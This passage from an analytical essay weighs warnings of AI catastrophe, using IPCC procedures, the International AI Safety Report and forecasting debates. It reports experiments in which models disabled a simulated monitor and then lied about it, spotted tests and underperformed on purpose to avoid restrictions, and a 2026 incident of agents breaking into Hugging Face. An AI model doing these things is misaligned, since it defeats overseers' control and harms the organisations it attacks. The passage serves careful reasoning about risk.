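The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is probably the best-known endorsement of the claim that AI poses a risk of human extinction. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories from companies that build AI.

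The statement committed its signatories to very little. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it asks nobody to stop doing anything, so the head of an AI company could sign it and continue to build more powerful AI. People with very different views could sign such a short text. Their signatures are fair evidence that they all thought the danger deserved serious attention, but not that they agreed about anything more specific. Signatories could also see which famous people had already signed, so their endorsements were less independent than private survey answers.

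Endorsements from the heads of AI companies are hard to weigh because these people have motives both to warn and to stay quiet. Saying that their product could kill everyone may frighten customers and invite regulation. It may also make the product sound powerful, make the company look responsible and encourage rules that small rivals cannot afford. Suppose a company head would sign a public warning 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 40% if it were not. The signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a professor with nothing to sell would sign 30% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, the ratio is 6. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why company heads' signatures should count as evidence, though less than their fame suggests.

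Employees of AI companies know the technology and have a stake in it. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of the leading companies. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

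Resigning makes self-interest a less plausible motive for a warning, but it doesn't make the person's view more independent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Because they had worked at the same company and Hubinger was responding to Coxon, their warnings are not two separate findings.

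Insiders' estimates also cover different periods and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of the three would not represent any of these forecasts.

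Sceptics also have interests at stake. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize run an AI start-up, which would suffer if the public became afraid of AI, and Yudkowsky's institute depends on donors who share his fears. A reader who discounts one side's endorsements for this reason should discount the other's too.

The claim that AI poses a more than negligible risk of catastrophe meets this marker, because large numbers of researchers have said so in private surveys that did not select them for being worried. Any particular figure, such as 10%, only partly meets it. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone does not meet it. The panel's rapid-progress scenario comes closest to the superintelligence their argument assumes, and in that scenario the median expert estimated a 10% chance that even a tenth of humanity would die.

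## How scientific assessment bodies make warnings credible

An assessment body reviews the science on a danger under published procedures that require its experts to read the evidence together, answer critics and agree on wording. Experts answering a survey give their opinions separately and don't have to defend them. The best-known assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988. More than a thousand volunteer scientists summarise published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own.

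The scientists on an assessment body mostly read the same papers, so the strength of their agreement as evidence depends on how well the body's procedure catches mistakes.

### How the climate panel writes a report

In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to examine that procedure. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) describes these steps:

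1. The 194 member governments agree on an outline and elect the scientists who will lead the work.
2. Those leaders choose authors from people whom governments, observer organisations and other experts have nominated. Each team is supposed to mix viewpoints, skills and regions.
3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors revise the draft and send it to the same experts and to governments. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.
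5. The authors finish the report, and government delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

Each step had weaknesses. The IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors, and scientists in developing countries complained that their governments did not always nominate the best people. Some critics said that lead authors left out views they disagreed with. Reviewers sent in about 90,000 comments on drafts of the 2007 report, more than the authors could answer carefully. The scientists in charge of writing each volume also picked its review editors, so the review was not fully independent.

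Line-by-line approval drew the most complaints. The meetings last several days and often end with an all-night session, which favours large delegations and people with more stamina. The authors can refuse any change that contradicts the full report, but delegates can still influence what the summary emphasises.

Governments' interests make their approval both awkward and useful. An oil-exporting country has reasons to reject a sentence about the harm from burning oil, so its approval is better evidence for that sentence than the approval of a country with no such reasons. Governments that have accepted the wording also find it harder to disown later.

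### Likelihood and confidence

Words such as "probably" mean different things to different people, so the IPCC attaches numbers to them. The scientists who covered the physical climate used this scale in the 2007 report:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Extremely likely | More than 95% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
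| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | Less than 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

The terms describe only probability, not severity. On this scale a 5% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely", which is accurate but sounds far too reassuring. Readers who see the terms without the numbers also tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

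In 2007 the IPCC had a confidence scale as well as a likelihood scale. On the confidence scale, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The InterAcademy Council could not see what having both scales achieved. For example, instead of saying you have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes, you could just say that two sixes are extremely unlikely.

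Likelihood and confidence are easier to tell apart if the dice belong to a stranger. You might still put the chance of two sixes at 1 in 36, but you would have less confidence in that figure, because the dice could be loaded. The IPCC's newer *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told authors how to use the two scales consistently. As the IPCC's *Technical Summary* explains, authors still express likelihood as a probability, but they now express confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is, how good and consistent it is, and how far experts agree.

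The review found a more serious misuse in the 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, where some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. The reviewers recommended giving a probability only for a well-defined outcome with enough evidence behind it, and explaining where the probability came from.

### Glaciers gone by 2035

The same volume contained the IPCC's most famous mistake, a claim that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The claim came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF that had not been peer-reviewed. IPCC rules allowed such sources but required authors to check their quality.

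Reviewers had a chance to stop the claim that the glaciers would disappear by 2035. Six experts read that part of the first draft and none criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the text also gave 2035 as the date by which the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres. The authors wrote in their log that they "missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers, and the review editors let the claim through. India's government called a passage in the draft summary "very drastic" and asked the authors to give a reference or delete it. They cut the passage from the summary but left the date in the chapter.

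Glaciologists outside the process exposed the error in late 2009. Graham Cogley, of Trent University in Canada, traced the date through a 1999 magazine article to an Indian scientist's remarks. He also found a 1996 report that gave the same two areas, 500,000 and 100,000 square kilometres, but for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and with the year 2350. Somebody had probably miscopied 2350 as 2035. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010 (The Washington Times, 2010), nearly three years after publishing it.

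Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review of the IPCC, conceded in Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* that the errors had dented the panel's credibility. The mistake did not affect the main findings on human-caused warming. His committee could work out exactly how the IPCC's own review had failed because the panel had kept and published every comment and reply. Few organisations that issue warnings leave critics such a complete record. An organisation that has admitted no errors may have made none, or may have no way of finding them.

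The review mainly recommended stronger review editors, clear criteria for choosing authors, stricter handling of sources without peer review, and a small executive committee that could act between yearly meetings. In 2011 the IPCC created the executive committee, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and wrote a procedure for correcting published errors. It did not give the committee the three independent members the reviewers had wanted. At least one of the changes that followed had begun before the review appeared. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) notes that the heads of its working groups had met to rewrite the uncertainty guidance in July 2010, weeks earlier.

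### Does consensus hide the worst cases?

The glacier claim was too alarming, but many scientists think the IPCC more often understates the danger. The 2007 report projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea, because the models could not represent it. The report mentioned the omission, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues complained in *Science* that year that the drive for consensus had led the IPCC to downplay extreme possibilities. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and others argued in 2013 that climate scientists are more afraid of looking alarmist than of looking complacent.

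In a hypothetical case, ten authors discuss whether the sea will rise by more than a metre. Seven put the chance at 2% and three put it at 30%. All ten can sign a statement that the rise is "likely" to stay below a metre, because "likely" requires only a 66% chance. Readers cannot tell from the statement that three authors see a 30% chance of a larger rise.

The IPCC can describe an extreme outcome without claiming that its authors agree on the probability. In 2021 it wrote, with low confidence, that it could not rule out sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. That is more useful to someone designing a sea wall than a narrow range that everyone accepts.

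The bias is not always towards caution. The InterAcademy Council cites a Dutch government agency's finding that the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change emphasized harm more than the full report did, and that governments had agreed to this emphasis.

### Ozone panels and adjustable limits

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy ozone, has three expert panels that report at least every four years. One covers the science, one covers effects on health and the environment, and one covers technology and costs. Governments negotiate the limits on the gases, but not the wording of the scientific panel's findings.

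The Montreal Protocol allows governments to tighten the limits on any gas it already covers by a decision that binds all members after about six months, without ratification. Covering a new gas requires an amendment that countries must ratify. In 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990, after the first round of panel reports, they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for wealthy countries up to 1996.

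Governments did not need to settle how bad ozone loss would be before they agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, because they could correct a limit that was too weak a few years later. Scientists could also check countries' production figures by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 a group of them found that one chlorofluorocarbon, CFC-11, was declining too slowly to match those figures. Other researchers traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and in 2022 the protocol's scientific panel reported that emissions had fallen again.

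### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. It began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared review of the science. The British government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and staff at Britain's AI Security Institute run its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

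More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. The contributors include prominent sceptics, such as Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, as well as people who are worried, such as Geoffrey Hinton, also a senior adviser. The report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, so their names are not endorsements of its claims. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical comments but did not sign off on the wording. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

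Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the result would be so bad. The 2026 edition again describes wide disagreement, and traces it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it, all three of which would have to go wrong for control to be lost.

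They presented the evidence on each of these separately. In one laboratory test, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and in some experiments models did worse on purpose after learning that a high score would restrict their use. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers. The writers concluded that current systems were not capable enough to pose the risk, but gave no probability for future systems and no level of confidence.

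| | Climate panel | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in the text | Approve the summary line by line | None in the scientific panel's wording | Nominate advisers, who comment |
| How often | Every five to eight years | At least every four years | About once a year |
| Link to binding rules | Informs separate climate treaties | Treaty members can tighten limits in response | None |
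| Evidence on the main danger | Long records of temperature, ice and emissions | Direct measurements of gases and ozone | Laboratory tests and a few incidents |

The AI report also lists no review editors. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. His public warnings about AI since 2023 are no reason to distrust him, but a reviewer who thinks he has overstated or understated something has nobody else to appeal to.

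### A newer panel and a wider definition

A yearly report can still fall behind. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel on AI was better placed to respond. It has 40 members and must report every year, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. It released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's central worry is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel presented a further report about the break-in and the risk of losing control.

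Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". On a quick reading, experts went in seven months from saying that AI could not yet cause loss of control to saying that all the conditions for it had been met.

Part of the change is in the definition. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel counts as loss of control any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The February definition required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. People did stop the break-in, so it does not meet the February definition, but it comes close to the UN panel's. A reader should check which definition a warning uses before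 deciding that the experts have become more alarmed. The two bodies also share a chair, so their agreement does not come from two separate groups.

The new evidence is still significant because agents did something outside a laboratory that the February report had described mainly in tests. But the incident alone does not establish the panel's statement that current training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own". According to Hindustan Times, the agents were looking for answers to a benchmark test. That could be a goal of their own, or the goal their testers gave them, pursued by forbidden means. An IPCC author would have to state how much evidence supports each reading and how much experts agree.

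### Assessing a danger with few observations

Critics might say that an assessment body is useless for AI because nobody has seen a permanent loss of control, so there is nothing to assess. By the rule the InterAcademy Council recommended, authors should not give a probability for it. But they can still grade the steps that lead there, and the climate panel's scale of evidence and agreement needs no probabilities. A rough attempt, using judgements that a panel might dispute, looks like this:

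| Step | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Some models deceive testers or evade monitoring in experiments | Much | High |
| Some models can tell a test from real use | Medium | High |
| Agents can break into outside organisations without instructions to do so | Limited, but from real incidents | High |
| Safety methods that work now will fail on much more capable systems | Limited | Low |
| Such a failure would leave humans unable to regain control | Limited | Low |

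If the whole argument had a single grade, readers might think "much evidence" applied to the last step in the table, or dismiss the experiments because of "limited evidence". Grading each step also shows researchers what to study next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for assessing the risk of loss of control among the subjects that need work, so a panel that announced a precise probability of it now would be claiming to have a method that the field is still trying to develop.

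Repeated assessment can improve the grades for the middle steps, because each new generation of AI lets researchers check again whether the old safety methods still work. It can do much less for the last step, whether humans could regain control, because humans might already have lost control by the time a panel had much evidence about it.

Governments could act before then by following the example of the ozone treaty. They could agree now on modest limits and on the findings that would tighten or relax them, and ask a panel to report at fixed intervals on whether those findings had appeared. For example, another break-in after a company had announced a fix might trigger limits on its agents' access to the internet. Some AI companies already publish plans of this kind, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that issued or updated one in 2025. Most are voluntary, though, and the companies can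 change them.

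## Separating belief from group identity

An assessment body brings together people who disagree, but most warnings come from groups whose members chose one another. Some members may keep repeating a claim because they would lose friends, work or standing if they dropped it. A reader can ask whether members face such losses, and whether people outside the group reach the same belief on their own.

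Suppose Farid works for a charity that warns that a dam is unsafe. He rents a room from a colleague and met most of his friends through the job. He would give the warning 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because he would have to give up so much to disagree. His warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. An engineer with no such ties might give it 95% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, a ratio of about 3.2. Farid may sincerely believe the warning, since people find it easy to believe what their friends believe. His ties make his warning less informative, but they are not evidence that the dam is sound.

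People who fear the same danger seek one another out whether or not the danger is real, so the existence of a community is weak evidence about whether a warning is justified. Climate scientists share employers, conferences and friends, and one who declared global warming a mistake would lose standing. Acceptance by outsiders with reasons to object is stronger evidence. Oil-exporting governments, for example, accept the climate scientists' main findings when they approve the IPCC's summaries.

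### How loyalties shape fear

In 1987 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people's general outlook shapes which technologies they fear. An egalitarian who distrusts big companies may readily believe a nuclear reactor is unsafe, while an individualist who admires free enterprise may distrust the reactor's critics.

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School studied how such splits persist when good evidence is available. Kahan (2013) notes that American conservatives are confident that engineers can bury nuclear waste safely deep underground, while liberals dispute it. He finds these disagreements more puzzling than disagreements about values, because evidence ought to settle them. He argues that one voter's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an unpopular opinion can make friends respect that voter less. Each person therefore has a reason to agree with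 their friends, even though everyone would be better off if they all followed the science.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and his colleagues tested whether skill with numbers protects people from this. Participants judged what a table of results implied. To take simpler figures than theirs, suppose that 150 of 200 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 85 of 100 who did not. Many people compare 150 with 85 and decide that the cream works, but only 75% of the users got better, against 85% of the others.

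Participants who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream problem. When other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a gun-control law, they made more mistakes if the correct answer went against their politics. The political divide was widest among those who were best with numbers. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) defines "motivated numeracy" as people with high reasoning capacity using it selectively to protect beliefs they value.

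Attempts to repeat the experiment have produced mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failed replication in 2017. Kahan objected that they had too few participants to detect the effect and had changed the design, and he published a successful replication. Researchers in Western Europe later replaced gun control with immigration policy and tested 746 participants, considerably fewer than planned. They reproduced the basic effect but found no extra polarisation among the people best with numbers. The claim that skilled reasoners are the most partisan is therefore less well supported than the claim that partisanship affects reasoning.

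Even the secure part of Kahan's results is of limited use for judging a warning. Democrats who accept human-caused warming out of loyalty to their party are still right about it. Hughes points out in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* that most such studies concern fairly mundane risks, such as handguns and mobile phone radiation. He thinks deeper biases affect how people judge threats to the whole species. Applying Kahan's results to AI also means replacing loyalty to a political party with loyalty to a movement, an employer or a profession.

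### Signs to look for

Nobody can observe directly what a person would lose by changing their mind, but several things give it away:

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Members dispute the central claim in public and keep their place | They can afford to doubt it |
| People leave the group and keep the belief | They don't hold it just to belong |
| People change their minds and stay | Membership doesn't depend on agreeing |
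| Funders who don't share the belief pay for some of the work | Researchers could report the opposite and still get paid |
| Some converts had no friends or colleagues in the group | Something other than company persuaded them |

These signs can mislead. A group may enjoy arguing about details while treating its main claim as settled, so it matters what its dissenters dispute. Few people will pay to investigate a danger they consider imaginary, so a lack of outside funding counts only slightly against a warning.

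### Ties among people who worry about AI

People who worry about AI argue in public about whether they are right. Barnett's criticism of MIRI and the Mechanize essay both drew detailed replies on LessWrong, a forum many of them use. But a group can allow dissent and still hear little of it. Peter McCluskey, the investor who tried out Clarke and Eddy's test, also took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. He wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI advances were hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

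Many of these people also share funders and employers. Carlsmith and Cotra both wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to found. Yudkowsky, Soares, Harms and Bensinger have all worked at MIRI, and a researcher there who decided that superintelligence would be safe would have little reason to stay. The founders of Mechanize have the opposite incentive. Hinton and Coxon removed only one of these ties when they left their employers, because they kept the approval of other worried people.

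The best evidence against a purely social explanation comes from people outside these circles. Hinton and Bengio, for example, became alarmed after seeing what language models could do. AI Impacts chose its survey respondents by where they had published, not by their social ties. In one of its surveys, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

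The same paper reports a new survey of AI experts, in which those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps only worried people study them. Another possibility is that some people are pessimistic about everything. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasters' estimates for a kind of catastrophe that seems unrelated to AI. The third of forecasters who were most concerned about AI put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, while the third who were least concerned put it at 0.01%. The paper suggests that unduly pessimistic people may be more likely to study catastrophes and become experts on them. In that case, experts could share a mistake without having influenced one another.

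The broad claim that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe partly meets this marker. Outsiders have reached it, but many of the people who developed the detailed arguments for it would lose a lot by abandoning it. The claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone does worse, because its best-known defenders all work at MIRI. Some people outside MIRI's staff hold similar views, though. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%.

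### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's debate between sceptical and worried forecasters tested whether people would agree if they understood each other better. This was a serious possibility, because critics of the 2022 tournament had complained that participants had seen too little of the best arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

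The researchers chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. For the other side, they sought 11 people likely to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates.

The work ran through April and May 2023:

1. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended.
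2. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates.
3. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

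They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

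The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but the debate explains little of that change. Six worried forecasters lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved.

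Each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as their opponents put them, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. The participants also could not find a near-term event that would settle the matter. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

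### Loyalty or different starting points

Some of the results look like group loyalty. The most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters changed their minds. For the worried side, the second most informative was whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, changed theirs. The median sceptic would learn nothing from a change of mind among alignment researchers. One sceptic complained that the worried side spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

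Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, which is a sensible way to use other people's opinions. But someone simply following friends could give the same answer, so we can't tell the two apart from the answers alone.

Honest disagreement could also produce the result. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start with the same probabilities, know each other's current estimates and trust each other's rationality. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful. Suppose a worried forecaster at 25% and a sceptic at 0.1% see the same evidence and agree that it doubles the odds of catastrophe. The first should move to 40% and the second to about 0.2%. Both have reasoned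 correctly, but the gap between them has grown by about 15 points. Evidence would have to multiply the sceptic's odds by 333 to bring the sceptic to 25%, and eight weeks of discussion will rarely produce evidence that strong.

The two sides did start from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried forecasters thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried forecasters were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. They asked what would have to go right for humanity to survive, while the sceptics asked what would have to go wrong. Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed in much the same way about multiplying probabilities.

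On other questions the camps were close or divided internally. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, and the median worried forecaster gave 88%. For at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median worried forecaster 40%. Both camps were split on whether economic growth above 15% in a single year would make catastrophe more or less likely, with ten participants saying more, eight saying less and four saying it would make no difference. People repeating their camp's position would probably have agreed with the rest of their camp, although neither camp may have had a position on such an unusual question.

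*Why They Disagree* (2025) compares arguments about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast and concludes that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect, and much less in their morals. This is consistent with honest disagreement, but it doesn't rule out loyalty as the reason, because Kahan's examples are also disputes over facts and he attributes them to loyalty.

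Such exercises also tend to change few minds on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. All 13 projects had finished or nearly finished, and people whose collaborations collapse may change their minds even less. The small movement on AI risk is therefore weak evidence that people who expect the end of the world are unusually resistant to changing their minds.

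A better test will come as the cruxes resolve, because the participants stated in advance how each event would change their estimates. One crux was whether an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power, for example by hacking on its own initiative, and lead its developer to try to disable or destroy it. The break-in at Hugging Face comes close to meeting the power-seeking condition. Any of the 11 sceptics whose estimate has not moved since July 2026 should be able to explain why the break-in doesn't meet it. If, by 2030, METR and similar groups have found no AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the worried forecasters should become less worried, as they said they would.

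## Trying the markers on past warnings

One way to check the seven markers is to grade old warnings and see whether the true ones score better than the false ones. Each marker sounds reasonable, but the Cassandra Coefficient also sounded reasonable until McCluskey tried it on Madoff.

### Rules for a fair trial

It is easy to cheat without meaning to when you know how a story ended. Three rules help.

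1. Use only documents that people published before the outcome. Ehrlich made his wager with Simon in 1980, for example, so it can't count in favour of a book about famine in the 1970s.
2. Choose cases without regard to how they came out. Clarke and Eddy's book, as Bayesian Investor notes, gives only a little space to warnings that failed. A fairer sample would be every warning of disaster that one newspaper printed in 1975, including the ones nobody remembers.
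3. Decide beforehand what would make the warning right. Otherwise a grader can count any bad harvest as a famine.

The selection of the six warnings below breaks the rule about choosing cases. People remember these warnings because of how they turned out, and anyone grading them now knows the outcomes. The exercise can show how the markers go wrong, but not how often.

- Ozone: in 1974 Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. They were right if researchers later measured a large loss and traced it to CFCs.
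- Famine: in *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was right if anything near that number did.
- Swine flu: in March 1976 David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control, recommended a vaccination programme for the whole country against a new strain of flu. The warning was right if the strain caused an epidemic the next winter.
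- New Orleans: in 2002 the city's newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, described how a hurricane could push water over the levees and drown the city, and in 2004 government planners rehearsed for such a storm. They were right if a hurricane flooded most of New Orleans.
- Year 2000: in February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, called the two-digit dates in old software a "worldwide collective crisis". It was right if date faults badly disrupted places that had made few repairs.
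- Pandemic: in September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It was right if a new virus killed millions.

Camping's prophecy for May 2011 serves as a control, since any useful set of markers should reject it.

### The grades

Three of the markers describe the claim:

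| Warning | Causal mechanism | Testable predictions | No date-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Met: chemists could test each reaction | Met: chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere | Met: losses over decades, given as ranges |
| Famine | Met: more mouths, and harvests that could not keep up | Met: India unable to feed itself by 1971 | Partly met: a whole decade, but stated as near certain |
| Swine flu | Partly met: a virus few people could resist, plus theories about cycles | Partly met: tests could show how dangerous the virus was | Partly met: one winter, inferred from a few past epidemics |
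| New Orleans | Met: a storm surge pours into a city below sea level | Partly met: depended on a storm, but smaller storms could check the models | Met: engineers gave a chance per year |
| Year 2000 | Partly met: sound for old accounting software, speculative for chips | Met: faults should appear during 1999 | Met: the date followed from the fault |
| Pandemic | Met: an animal virus infects people, and travellers spread it | Partly met: few signs to look for beforehand | Partly met: "when, not if", usually without odds |
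| Camping | Not met | Not met: nothing to check before the day | Not met |

The other four describe the people who gave the warning:

| Warning | Updating on evidence | Willingness to bet | Independent experts | Separate from group identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Met: estimates went up and down with new measurements | Partly met: reputations, but no money | Met: national science academies reviewed it | Met: CFC makers paid for some of the research |
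| Famine | Not met: later editions moved the famines into the 1980s as well | Met: Ehrlich had one child, as he urged others to | Partly met: many biologists agreed, many economists did not | Partly met: he helped found a campaign on the same claim |
| Swine flu | Partly met: officials reconsidered, then carried on | Partly met: reputations and public money | Met: a unanimous vote of flu experts | Met: no movement to belong to |
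| New Orleans | Cannot be tested: little contrary evidence arrived | Not met | Met: storm modellers, engineers and emergency planners | Met: a newspaper, a university and several agencies |
| Year 2000 | Partly met: some experts grew calmer, most officials did not | Met: companies spent billions of their own | Partly met: many of the experts sold repairs | Partly met: many people's jobs depended on it |
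| Pandemic | Partly met: the mild flu pandemic of 2009 changed plans more than warnings | Partly met: foundations paid for vaccine research | Met: virologists, health officials and intelligence analysts | Met: the warners had little else in common |
| Camping | Not met | Met: his followers gave up $500 for $5 | Not met | Not met: his followers had come for him or the prophecy |

Some of these grades could reasonably be a step higher or lower, as the swine flu row shows. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, describes what officials knew. In January 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains had tended to appear late in one flu season and return in force in the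 next, so officials had good reason to worry.

Officials also had two theories about cycles. One was that a virulent strain came back every 60 or 70 years. The other was that major epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. This made another seem plausible in 1977, although eleven years after 1968 is 1979. Neither theory included a cause for the interval, so this part of the case was closer to Camping's count of days than to virology.

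The grade for expert endorsement depends on which documents you read. President Gerald Ford asked leading flu scientists for advice, and they voted unanimously for mass vaccination. Many of them thought the discussion was a formality because Ford seemed to have decided already, and one historian argues that the organisers of the congressional hearings kept dissenters out. A reader in March 1976 saw only a unanimous vote and would have graded the marker "met". Someone who knows that the epidemic never came will be tempted to look for flaws in the vote and lower the grade.

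### What happened

Readers can compare the warnings roughly by giving two points for each marker rated "met", one for "partly met" and none for "not met", and leaving out any marker that nobody could test.

| Warning | Outcome | Right? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third | Yes | 13 of 14 |
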